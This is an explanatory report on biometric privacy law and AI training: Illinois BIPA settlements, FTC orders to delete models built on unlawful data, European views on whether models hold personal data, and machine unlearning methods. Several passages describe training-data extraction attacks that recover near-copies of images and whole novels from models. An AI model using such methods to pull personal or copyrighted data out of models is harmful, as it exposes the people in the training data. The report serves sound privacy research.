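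Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect *Clay* to lower the value of settlements, but it hasn't ended the suits. A federal judge certified a workers' class against Universal Intermodal Services, one of the companies in the *Clay* appeals (Law360, *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*). Potentially thousands of truck drivers can also proceed with a suit against Union Pacific over fingerprint scans (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).

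For AI training, one recovery per person makes the cost of losing quite modest. Suppose a company trains a speech model on a million Americans without asking. If they are distributed like the US population, about 38,000 live in Illinois, and the damages come to $38 million at the lower rate or $190 million at the higher one. A large AI company could treat that as a licence fee paid after the fact. The damages become a serious threat only when the company scans its own users, as Apple allegedly did with Siri, because the class can then include a large part of the state.

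### What the settlements paid

Few of the large companies have let a BIPA case reach a verdict. Leaving Clearview AI's unusual settlement aside, these are the main agreements.

| Defendant | Year | Conduct at issue | Sum | Payment per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2021 | Face templates for suggesting whom to tag in photographs | $650 million | At least $345 |
| Google | 2022 | Grouping faces in Google Photos | $100 million | About $95 |
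| TikTok | 2022 | Taking face data and other private information through the app | $92 million | About $167 in Illinois, $28 elsewhere |
| Instagram | 2023 | Face recognition on users' photographs | $68.5 million | Probably about $30 |
| Meta (Texas) | 2024 | Facebook's face recognition | $1.4 billion | None; the state receives the money |
| Google (Texas) | 2025 | Face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing | $1.375 billion | None; the state receives the money |

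The two Texas figures are not quite comparable, since Google's covers several complaints unrelated to biometrics. The TikTok settlement also resolved claims under other federal and state privacy laws, and people across the United States could file claims.

Facebook's settlement is the best documented. *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that about 22% of the class filed claims, compared with 4% to 9% in a typical consumer case. Judge James Donato had pressed the parties to do better than letters and newspaper notices, so Facebook told users about the settlement through its own notifications. Anyone who tried to leave the claims website without filing a claim had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others.

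JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) reports 1.6 million claimants. At a 22% claims rate, that implies a class of roughly 7.3 million, for whom damages at the lower rate would have been $7.3 billion. Facebook therefore paid about 9% of what it risked. Judge Donato had rejected an earlier $550 million deal partly because he thought the discount was too steep. The payment was as high as $345 only because most of the class never claimed. If everyone had, each person would have received about $76.

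Settlements also leave parts of the law unclear. Yew and Xiang observe that most companies settled before a court could clarify the technical questions. That is one reason lawyers are still arguing, 18 years after Illinois passed the act, over whether an embedding is a scan of face geometry.

### What companies did differently

Facebook changed the most. It made face recognition opt-in in 2019, four years into the suit. Judge Donato wrote that the first settlement did not appear to require any meaningful change in Facebook's conduct. The second required Facebook to switch the feature off for everyone who had not agreed to it. Facebook also had to delete the templates of class members who had not used it for three years, and those of other class members unless they gave express consent after a separate explanation. A product manager confirmed under oath that the new default would apply worldwide.

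In November 2021 Facebook went much further and shut the system down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021), more than a third of its daily users had opted in, and it promised to delete more than a billion templates. The settlement class was less than 1% of that number. A law in one state may therefore have helped change a product worldwide, but it is hard to say how much it helped, because the FTC had imposed its own consent rule on Facebook's face recognition in 2019 and a former employee had just leaked damaging internal documents. Facebook attributed the shutdown to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules.

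*Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford's remark that Facebook was deleting a billion face scans while keeping DeepFace, the model behind the system. A company that keeps the model can rebuild the deleted face templates from its users' photographs at any time. AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system* (2021) reports that Facebook also said it would keep using face recognition elsewhere in a limited way.

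Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024, when it announced tests to catch fraudulent ads that use celebrities' pictures and to let people back into hacked accounts with a video selfie. It excluded Illinois, Texas, Britain, the European Union and South Korea from the tests, but later extended them to Britain and the EU. Meta says it deletes the face data after a single comparison, much as Facebook deleted Clayton Zellmer's face signature. The plaintiffs in the smart-glasses suit allege that Meta does much more than this.

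The other settlements changed less. TikTok agreed not to collect biometric data through its app unless its privacy policy disclosed the collection and the law allowed it. *In re TikTok, Inc. Consumer Priv. Litig.* (N.D. Ill. 2022) describes the settlement as including "broad injunctive relief", but this promise worked as a disclosure rule. In June 2021, while the settlement was awaiting approval, TikTok added faceprints and voiceprints to the policy. Google said its settlement with Texas required no changes to its products. Instagram's settlement seems to have been mainly about money, since Meta had already shut down the Facebook system.

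None of the six agreements appears to have required a company to destroy or retrain a model, or to stop training on people's pictures. Plaintiffs could have asked for these terms, because BIPA allows "other relief, including an injunction". But a settlement reflects what the two sides want. Users in the class gain little from the deletion of a model they cannot see, and their lawyers are paid out of the settlement fund.

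The most visible effect of the damages is that some products and features are unavailable in Illinois. Yew and Xiang report that Google's Nest cameras do not offer their familiar-face feature there. Amazon left Illinois out when it launched a similar feature for Ring doorbells in late 2025. Google's art selfies, Sony's robot dog and Meta's translated Reels are also unavailable there. Everalbum, a photo app, asked for consent to face recognition only in a few places, including Illinois.

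The act comes closer to requiring some of these omissions than others. A doorbell camera scans the faces of visitors, who have signed nothing and cannot practically be asked to, so withholding the feature is close to what the act requires. A selfie app has one user, who could tap a button to consent. A company that withholds the feature there is probably worried that a mistake in the consent form could cost it $1,000 or $5,000 per person.

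No published study seems to have measured BIPA's effects by comparing how companies handle biometric data in Illinois and in similar states, before and after the law or the *Rosenbach* ruling. The evidence is a set of examples, mostly of large technology companies, and doesn't cover the many firms that may have quietly stopped using biometric scanners or never bought them.

### The case against BIPA suits

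Workers brought most BIPA suits over employers' use of finger or hand scanners as timeclocks, not over face recognition on the internet. Often the employer had bought the scanners from a vendor and had never heard of the act. Business groups told the justices in the White Castle case that the damages could be ruinous, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used that threat to inflate their demands.

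Defenders of the law can reply that workers were the people least able to refuse a scan. The legislature acted after Pay By Touch, which ran finger-scan payments in Illinois shops, went bankrupt and left customers unsure who would get their prints. A fingerprint on a timeclock vendor's server carries the same risk. White Castle allegedly collected workers' fingerprints without consent for ten years after the act took effect, although a consent form would have cost it very little.

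But the remedy does little for those workers, because an employer can require them to sign the release and then keep scanning as before. These suits probably improved notices and retention policies more than they reduced fingerprint collection. The law restricts companies more when they cannot easily get a signature, as with visitors to a house or strangers in a photograph.

Lawyers' fees also draw complaints. In the Facebook case, the lawyers asked for $110 million and received $97.5 million, according to Hill's *Settlement awards hundreds of millions to plaintiffs*. That was 15% of the fund, and they had worked for more than five years on an untested statute with no guarantee of being paid. The criticism is stronger for small settlements, where the lawyers' share is often about a third, because the suits are alike and most of the work is routine.

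The complaint about lost features is harder to dismiss. After Facebook shut down its face recognition system, its automatic picture descriptions for blind users could no longer name the people shown. *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here's why I don't trust it* reproduces the company's announcement, which mentioned this effect. Blind users lost a useful way to learn which friends were in a photograph, and a law that separated such uses from surveillance would have been better. But Facebook chose to close the whole system, and BIPA's consent rule didn't force that loss on users who had opted in.

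### Attempts to override state law

Congress could end this kind of enforcement by overriding state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and BIPA remains in force.

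BIPA might have survived even the House version, which made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology, because it applies to a fingerprint reader from 2008 in the same way as to a neural network. Suits over AI training are more vulnerable than the rest. A narrower federal law that protected AI development, as the Texas exemption already does, could block them without affecting the timeclock cases.

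## Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

The big settlements under state law let the companies keep the models they had trained. The FTC has gone further in several cases and ordered companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement.

Disgorgement usually means giving up money made by breaking the law. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, extended the idea to data in a February 2021 speech, which Singer and Goodyear (2021) quote in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. She wanted violators to give up both the data and "the benefits", meaning the algorithms. A trained network keeps its weights after its training photographs are deleted, so an order to delete only the photographs lets the company keep the model. Tiffany Li, a law professor, calls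 what the data leave behind an "algorithmic shadow" in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022).

In its 2019 settlement with Google over YouTube's collection of children's data, the FTC had let the company keep the algorithms it trained on that data. Later that year the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy any algorithms derived from them, but the firm had already collapsed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described the order against the photo company Everalbum as apparently the first of its kind. This was right in the most important sense, because Everalbum was still in business and had a product to lose.

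### Everalbum's photo app

About 12 million people installed Ever, a photo storage app that Everalbum launched in 2015. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped a user's pictures by face and let the user attach names. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum at first turned face recognition on for every mobile app user, with no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union whether they wanted the feature, and kept it off unless they tapped "Yes". It did not ask users elsewhere until April 2019. Of the roughly 300,000 people who answered, about a quarter turned face recognition off.

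Friends used publicly available software at first, but Everalbum soon started building its own. It made four training datasets by combining millions of faces cropped from users' photographs with faces from public datasets. Its scripts selected faces that were sharp, large enough, and tagged with a name that appeared on enough other pictures, so users who had typed "Jane" or "Mom" under a face had unknowingly labelled the training data.

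| Dataset | Users whose photographs Everalbum left out | What it did with the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None because of where they lived | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Apparent residents of the US or EU | Discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Sent it to a US government institute for accuracy tests |
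| August 2019 | Anyone who had not turned face recognition on | Used it in the app and sold it to businesses as Paravision |

The businesses used Paravision for security, access control and payments. As the last row shows, the product on sale drew only on the albums of users who had said yes, which complicates the usual short account that Everalbum sold software trained on pictures it had no permission to use. But those users had agreed only to let Ever sort pictures of them and their friends into albums, not to help train a security product, and their friends had agreed to nothing.

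Both counts in the FTC's complaint against Everalbum are for deception, not unlawful training. A help page implied that face recognition ran only if the user had enabled it, which was untrue in most of the world until April 2019. The company also led users to believe that deactivating an account would delete their pictures. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts, but Everalbum kept everything they had uploaded until at least October 2019.

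### What Everalbum had to delete

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to destroy the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts within 30 days. Within 90 days, the company had to destroy every face embedding it had computed from the pictures of users who had not expressly consented. The same deadline applied to "Affected Work Product", which the order defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of the app.

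That definition is broad. The order counts an ordinary picture of an identifiable person as biometric information, whereas BIPA excludes photographs. The definition sets no minimum share, so one user's picture among millions would be enough to cover a model. It also makes no exception for consent, although the clause on embeddings does. Everalbum therefore had to delete its August 2019 model even though it had trained the model only on pictures from users who had opted in.

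"Developed" may also cover more than "trained". Microsoft's contractor downloaded IBM's face dataset to benchmark a product, not to train one. If engineers test a model on unlawful pictures and then adjust it based on the results, they have arguably developed it in part with those pictures. No court has had to decide what the phrase covers, because Everalbum agreed to the order and waived its right to challenge it.

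The FTC did not fine Everalbum. In a letter about the case, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021), the agency explained that Section 5 of the FTC Act does not allow civil penalties for a first offence, and urged Congress to change that. The deletion order was the only part of the settlement likely to cost the company much.

### What Paravision destroyed

Everalbum had already closed its photo app, Ever, when the FTC announced the settlement in January 2021. It blamed competition from Apple and Google. In September 2020 it had released a new face recognition model that it said used no data from Ever users. A representative told Biometric Update that the order "mirrors the course we had already set". The company then took the name of its business product, Paravision.

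So the order did not take the company's current product off the market. Based on the complaint, it would have covered the August 2019 model, which Paravision had replaced, and the version sent for government testing. It would also have covered any surviving copies of the two earlier models, because a company can stop using a model without erasing its files.

Outsiders know little more than that. The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report at the request of the World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group. Paravision's chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury in May 2022. In its one sentence on the deletion, Paravision states that it sent the FTC timely statements confirming that it had deleted what the order required. It does not list the models or explain how it looked for copies on engineers' machines or with customers.

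The FTC had the power to inspect records and interview staff, but there is no public sign that it did either. Even with an inspection, it would have been hard to prove that no copy remained, because anyone with access to a model file can duplicate it in minutes. The order relied instead on the risk of perjury and on fines of up to $43,280 for each later violation. Those risks probably give a company with a replacement model enough reason to tell the truth, but they are a weaker reason for a company whose whole business is the model it has to destroy.

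Paravision kept its engineers, its code, its customers and what it had learned from building four versions. In the month the order became final, it announced that it had raised $23 million, according to Paravision's *Newsroom*. In January 2026 it announced a project at Dubai's airport.

A company can comply fully with the Everalbum order and still train a replacement model on the faces of people who never consented. Paravision reported that it trains its products on pictures of its own employees, pictures bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe that must obtain consent, and public datasets. Public face datasets have often consisted of pictures whose subjects never agreed to this use, such as the Flickr photographs that IBM used.

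### The orders that followed

The FTC used the same remedy in March 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the settlement, which required the companies to destroy every model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part" with data the app had collected from children. They also paid $1.5 million, which the FTC could demand because the children's privacy law, unlike Section 5, allows fines for a first offence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data. There may have been no models to delete, and the clause looks like standard wording that the agency had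 begun to insert.

Two 2023 settlements with Amazon treated models differently. The FTC accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and of training algorithms on the footage without consent. Ring had to delete the models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, together with face embeddings from before 2018. The training was part of the alleged wrong, so deletion fits this case better than it fit Everalbum's.

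The order over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, concerned children's voice recordings that the company had kept too long. It barred Amazon from creating or improving products with recordings and location data that customers had asked it to delete. It does not appear to have required Amazon to destroy its existing speech models.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system was especially likely to produce false matches for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. Rite Aid had to delete customers' photographs and videos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part", Law360 reports. It also had to tell third parties to do the same, according to the FTC. This matters when a company buys its software, because the supplier may hold the model. But an order binds only the company that signed it,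 so Rite Aid could not force a supplier to comply. The five-year ban on using face recognition protected shoppers from false matches, while deleting the models mainly kept the pictures from being useful to anyone else.

| Order | Data | Effect on models | Biometric case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photographs in a storage app | Destroy all models developed even partly with them | Yes |
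| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's weight, food and activity records | Destroy all models developed even partly with them | No |
| Ring, 2023 | Home videos and face embeddings | Destroy models derived from unlawfully reviewed videos | Partly |
| Alexa, 2023 | Children's voice recordings, location data | No future product use of data that customers asked Amazon to delete | Voices, but under children's privacy law |
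| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers' photographs and videos | Destroy derived models and tell third parties to do so | Yes |

### Since 2025, and outside the United States

The FTC does not appear to have ordered anyone to delete a model since its leadership changed in January 2025. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement in March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained open. Neither the OkCupid settlement nor a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required any deletion (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency has also been undoing some of its earlier work on AI. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing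 Rulemaking* (2026).

Clarifai said it deleted the models it had trained on the OkCupid photographs, but no order required it to. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive elsewhere, for instance through licensing or in models derived from them. The deletion came twelve years after OkCupid handed over the photographs, and the order against Everalbum came almost four years after its first dataset. Few companies would still be selling face recognition models that old, so regulators who act this slowly usually destroy models that are already obsolete.

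Other countries have used the remedy less. The clearest example seems to be South Korea, where in January 2025 the data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts. Another payment service, Kakao Pay, had passed on the data used for the scores without its users' consent. The data were financial, not biometric. In Europe, authorities have ordered Clearview AI to delete people's pictures and templates, but deleting those does not delete the network that computes the templates. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, wrote in December 2024 that these authorities could order the erasure of a whole AI model if that was proportionate.

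### Whether deleting the whole model is fair

Supporters of the remedy argue mainly that it deters violations. A company that expects to keep its model has little reason to check where its data came from, particularly when the regulator cannot fine it for a first offence. Deletion is also simple to order, because nobody has to work out how much a given set of pictures improved the product. That calculation would be expensive, and the company would be better placed than the agency to argue about it.

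Slaughter's comparison with disgorgement is weaker than it sounds. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a court ordering disgorgement as equitable relief should take no more than the wrongdoer's net profits and should generally award the money to the victims. Deleting a model gives the victims no money, and it also destroys whatever the lawful data contributed. Singer and Goodyear instead compare the Everalbum order to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the rule that keeps evidence from an illegal search out of a criminal trial. One exception to that rule covers evidence the police would have found anyway, but the order has no equivalent for a model that would have turned out the same without the unlawful pictures.

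In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend's main objection to deletion orders is that they can be disproportionate. He accepts that deletion deters and can stop continuing harm, but argues that current orders ignore how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, or whether they contributed at all. He would have courts apply the factors they already consider before granting an injunction, including how culpable the defendant was, who would suffer from the order, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

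Suppose a developer spends $100 million training an image model on a billion pictures, and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, turn out to have been unlawfully obtained. If the cost is divided evenly, those pictures account for $1,000 of it, but deleting the model would cost the developer the full $100 million. Removing the pictures would change the model's quality too little to measure. If errors fall with the amount of data roughly as *N*^(−0.3), a plausible rate, a model that is wrong 5% of the time would be wrong about 5.000015% of the time without them. Everalbum's case was very different, because the company had put millions of its users' faces into four datasets.

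The average can mislead, though, if the 10,000 pictures show 100 people 100 times each, with their names in the captions. The model may then have learned to recognise or draw those people, who have a real complaint however small their share of the data. They need the model to lose that ability. Deleting the whole model would achieve this, but it would be a huge loss for everyone else who uses it. Removing only what the model learned about those people would be the obvious compromise if developers could do it reliably.

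A purely proportional rule would weaken deterrence by making it rational for developers not to check their data. If a developer thinks it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught, it is worth spending up to $5 million on checks to avoid losing a $100 million model, but only $50 to avoid a $1,000 penalty.

I think the strongest argument against judging deletion by share alone is that small shares add up. If the developer took all of its billion pictures unlawfully, 10,000 from each of 100,000 websites, each website's users could complain, and each time the developer could truthfully answer that their pictures were 0.001% of the total. It would win every time and keep a model trained entirely on unlawful data. A workable test has to count everything the developer had no right to use, so somebody must be able to examine the whole dataset, not only the complainant's part.

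In the original hypothetical, with 10,000 unlawful pictures and the rest clean, deleting the model seems wrong unless the developer knew it was using unlawful pictures. A fine at least as large as the cost of proper checks would deter as well without taking a tool away from people who had done nothing wrong. The developer could also be required to leave the pictures out of its next training run, which would cost almost nothing, and to retire the current model by a fixed date. The Alexa order, which limits future use, is closer to this approach than the Everalbum order is. But Section 5 does not allow that fine, so whole-model deletion has partly substituted for a power that Congress has not granted.

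Deletion orders also harm users less as developers replace their models more often. If a new version is due in three months, a 90-day deadline like Everalbum's would hardly inconvenience users or the developer. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, as many companies now do, an order to destroy its own copy does not remove the copies others have downloaded.

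## Whether a trained model can be made to forget a person

Whether a developer can make a model forget 100 people without deleting the whole model depends on how the model stores what it learned about them. The operator of a face database can delete those people's templates, but a trained model has no separate record for each person. Each training picture shifts millions or billions of weights by tiny amounts, and later pictures shift the same weights again, so nobody can identify afterwards which part came from which picture. Machine unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in the training set, without retraining it in full.

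### What a model retains

Most of what a model retains is general. An image generator learns what noses look like from all its pictures together, and it would draw them about as well without the pictures of any one person. A language model also holds many facts about well-known people because thousands of pages repeat them, so it could still give a famous politician's place of birth if any one of those pages had been missing. But models also keep a small part of their training data nearly word for word or pixel for pixel, which researchers call memorisation.

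*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) gave early evidence that image generators can reproduce pictures they were trained on. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. Together with a similar test on Google's Imagen, this recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images. One was a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, which Stable Diffusion produced from her name. The researchers had picked the captions most likely to produce copies, but more than 99.9% of them produced none.

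Repetition seems to explain most of the copying. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compares two small image models trained on the same pictures, except that 64 of the pictures appeared between 2 and 800 times in one training set. The test was, roughly, to pass a picture through the model 50 times and find the highest noise setting at which the model still returned the same picture. For a picture with 400 copies that setting was 1.62, and for a picture with one copy it was 0.14. Pictures with eight or more copies had become stable points to which the model kept returning, while pictures that appeared once behaved like pictures from outside the training set.

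On this evidence, a private person whose snapshot is on one web page runs little risk that an image model will reproduce it, though results from a small model trained on tiny pictures may not fully hold for a large one. Developers now remove duplicates before training, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that this has made pixel-level copying much rarer in newer models. But if 5,000 photographers each took a different picture of a politician, removing duplicates leaves all 5,000 in the data, and the model can learn the face without copying any of them.

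Language models can copy far more, at least from famous texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. The results varied widely, but Meta's largest Llama 3 and 3.1 models appeared to have memorized most of several books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two whole novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most of its experiments, though, the output matched part of the first chapter and then often drifted away from the book.

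Testing only for exact copies will miss some of what a model has memorized. A model still discloses somebody's medical history if it gets one word wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes.

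Voice models that clone a speaker from a short sample depend much less on having that speaker in the training data. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Meta's Voicebox on 50,000 hours of English speech and measured how closely it imitated ten of the speakers. The average similarity to their real voices was 0.708. When the researchers retrained the model from scratch without those ten people, the average fell to 0.687, so nearly all of the model's ability to imitate them had come from other people's recordings.

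### Whether a model contains personal data

In Europe the right to erasure applies only to personal data, so a person can demand changes to a model only if the model contains some. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters.

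A developer that wants to call its model anonymous has to show that two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download has to withstand more than a model that only employees can access.

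The test is strict because it covers every person, so a model would probably fail if even one portrait, such as Lotz's, could be recovered from it. Some models fail by design, such as the EDPB's example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published five months earlier, takes the opposite view. A language model splits text into fragments called tokens, such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" for the name Mia Müller, and learns numbers that describe how tokens relate to each other. None of these tokens is about Mia Müller herself. The authority concluded that a language model stores no personal data, so people have rights only over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It added that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

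Hamburg's argument from fragments would also mean that a printed biography contains no personal data, because it consists of letters and no letter is about anybody. The important question is whether a reader can recover the order, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the two novels one token at a time. Hamburg's other argument, which is better, is that extraction attacks may not count, because they take expertise and access to the training data, and European law ignores means of identification that require disproportionate effort. But users can get facts about a well-known person from a chatbot without an attack, and people can recognise their own address without seeing the training data.

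Later guidance has mostly followed the EDPB. France's data protection authority, CNIL, sets out a method for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Under this method, the GDPR covers a model if someone could extract personal data from it by reasonably likely means. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, also started from the EDPB's opinion in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which ran until August 2025.

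The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, add a way to tell whether a conclusion about someone comes from that person's data. The test compares the results of running the same process, here training, on the full data and on the same data without anything about that person. If both results support the same conclusion, it rests on what the person has in common with other people. For example, a model may predict that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour, which does not mean that it contains Connor's data.

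Researchers judge unlearning by the same comparison, since a model that has forgotten Smith should behave like *A*(*D*′). But *A*(*D*′) exists only if the developer trains the model a second time.

Courts have added little so far. The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The court had not published its reasoning when the Forum wrote about the ruling, so it was unclear whether the judges had considered what a model contains.

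### From full retraining to output filters

The surest way to remove a person is to delete their data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. Retraining for each request would be impractical for a model that cost $100 million. If the developer instead waits for its next training run, the old version stays in use until then. According to the National Law Review, CNIL accepts that the cost and complexity of a request about a model are relevant to how a company must respond.

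Finding a person's data can also be difficult. A developer can search captions for Ana's name, but to find her unlabelled pictures among a billion, it would have to compute an embedding of every face and compare it with a template of hers. BIPA does not allow it to scan other people's faces without their written release, even to honour her request.

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for removal requests. It might split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and average their answers. If all of Ana's data are in one part, removing them means retraining one model in 20, which takes 5% of the original computation. The saving shrinks quickly as requests add up. If 50 people ask at once and each person's data are in one randomly chosen part, the expected share of models to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/20)^50, or about 92%. Each model also learns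 from only a twentieth of the data, which would badly weaken a general language model.

Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and changes it with a short burst of further training. The usual objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*J*(*θ*) = *λ* · *L*_r(*θ*) − (1 − *λ*) · *L*_f(*θ*)

Here *θ* represents the model's weights. *L*_f is the average loss, or error, on the forget data, which is all the training data about the person. *L*_r is the average loss on the retain data, which is the rest of the training set or a sample of it. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retain data count. Minimizing *J* keeps the error on the retain data low and, because of the minus sign, raises the error on the person's data.

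The minus sign in *J* causes trouble because the loss it applies to has no upper limit. A language model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right word. The loss is 0.7 when *p* is one half, 6.9 when it is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Training can therefore lower *J* indefinitely by making the person's data less likely, and the damage spreads to weights that everyone else's data depend on. Negative preference optimisation, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names as a common alternative, weakens this push as the model forgets.

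An output filter blocks answers about a person and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is inexpensive and works the same day. CNIL recommended "robust filters" around a model in 2025, according to MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025). But the EDPB noted that measures on a model's outputs may do nothing against someone with direct access to it, so a filter protects people only while the developer keeps the weights private. A filter that looks for a name also blocks answers about everyone who shares it, and misses descriptions such as "the mayor's eldest daughter".

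Some methods change a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that steers a speech model's activations away from a chosen speaker's identity during generation, while trying to preserve rhythm and emotion. The method needs no retraining, and in the paper's experiments it also worked for speakers who were not in the training data.

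Leaving people out before training takes fewer resources than any of these methods. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest excluding certain kinds of website and filtering the collected text by its form. Such filters can catch e-mail addresses and phone numbers, which follow a pattern, but not a life story. A developer that wants to exclude one person's face still has the same search problem as before.

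### Ten voices

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make Voicebox unable to imitate their ten speakers. They had about 20 minutes of audio for each speaker and set aside five for the test. A separate speaker recognition network scored how similar the generated speech was to the sample the model was supposed to copy. Recordings of two different people typically score about 0.17.

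| Method | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors when copying the forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Raising the loss on the ten speakers | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Moving away from the original model's outputs for the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
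| Random-voice method | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Raising the loss on the ten speakers damaged the model for everyone, as expected for a loss with no upper limit. Pushing the model away from its original outputs taught it to answer those ten speakers with noise, although the method seems to work if one looks only at the first column.

The random-voice method trains the model toward a substitute voice, so no loss has to be negated. Given a text but no voice sample, Voicebox reads it in a voice that varies from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues used those readings as the target when the sample came from one of the ten speakers to be forgotten, and kept the ordinary target for everyone else. Training could then lower both losses together, with a weight *λ* of 0.2 on the retain data. They wanted the substitute voice to vary because a fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch, would be easy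 to reverse. Human listeners agreed with the scores, and their average rating for similarity to the forgotten speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28.

The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, cutting the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It is hard to call that forgetting, because the model had never been trained on that speaker's voice. The model must be able to tell Ana from Ben to answer her sample with a random voice and his with his own. The new weights therefore do something close to what a voiceprint does, and the developer needs recordings of Ana to produce them. BIPA's written release would be easy to get from someone who is asking for protection, but she has to hand over biometric data to be protected. Kim and colleagues add that people who sound like her might no longer be able to use the software.

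Deleting a person's data and preventing imitation are therefore separate duties. Retraining from scratch fully complies with an order to delete ten people's recordings, but the model can still imitate those people almost as well as before. The random-voice method stops the imitation without deleting anything.

### People in models that read pictures

For chat models that accept images, the aim is usually to break the link between a face and a name. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) explains why. A user who uploads a photograph has already seen the face, so making the model unable to recognize its features would protect nobody and would make the model worse at interpreting images. The benchmark uses invented people. Researchers teach a model about them, then try to make it forget some of them, so they know exactly what the model learned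 and when.

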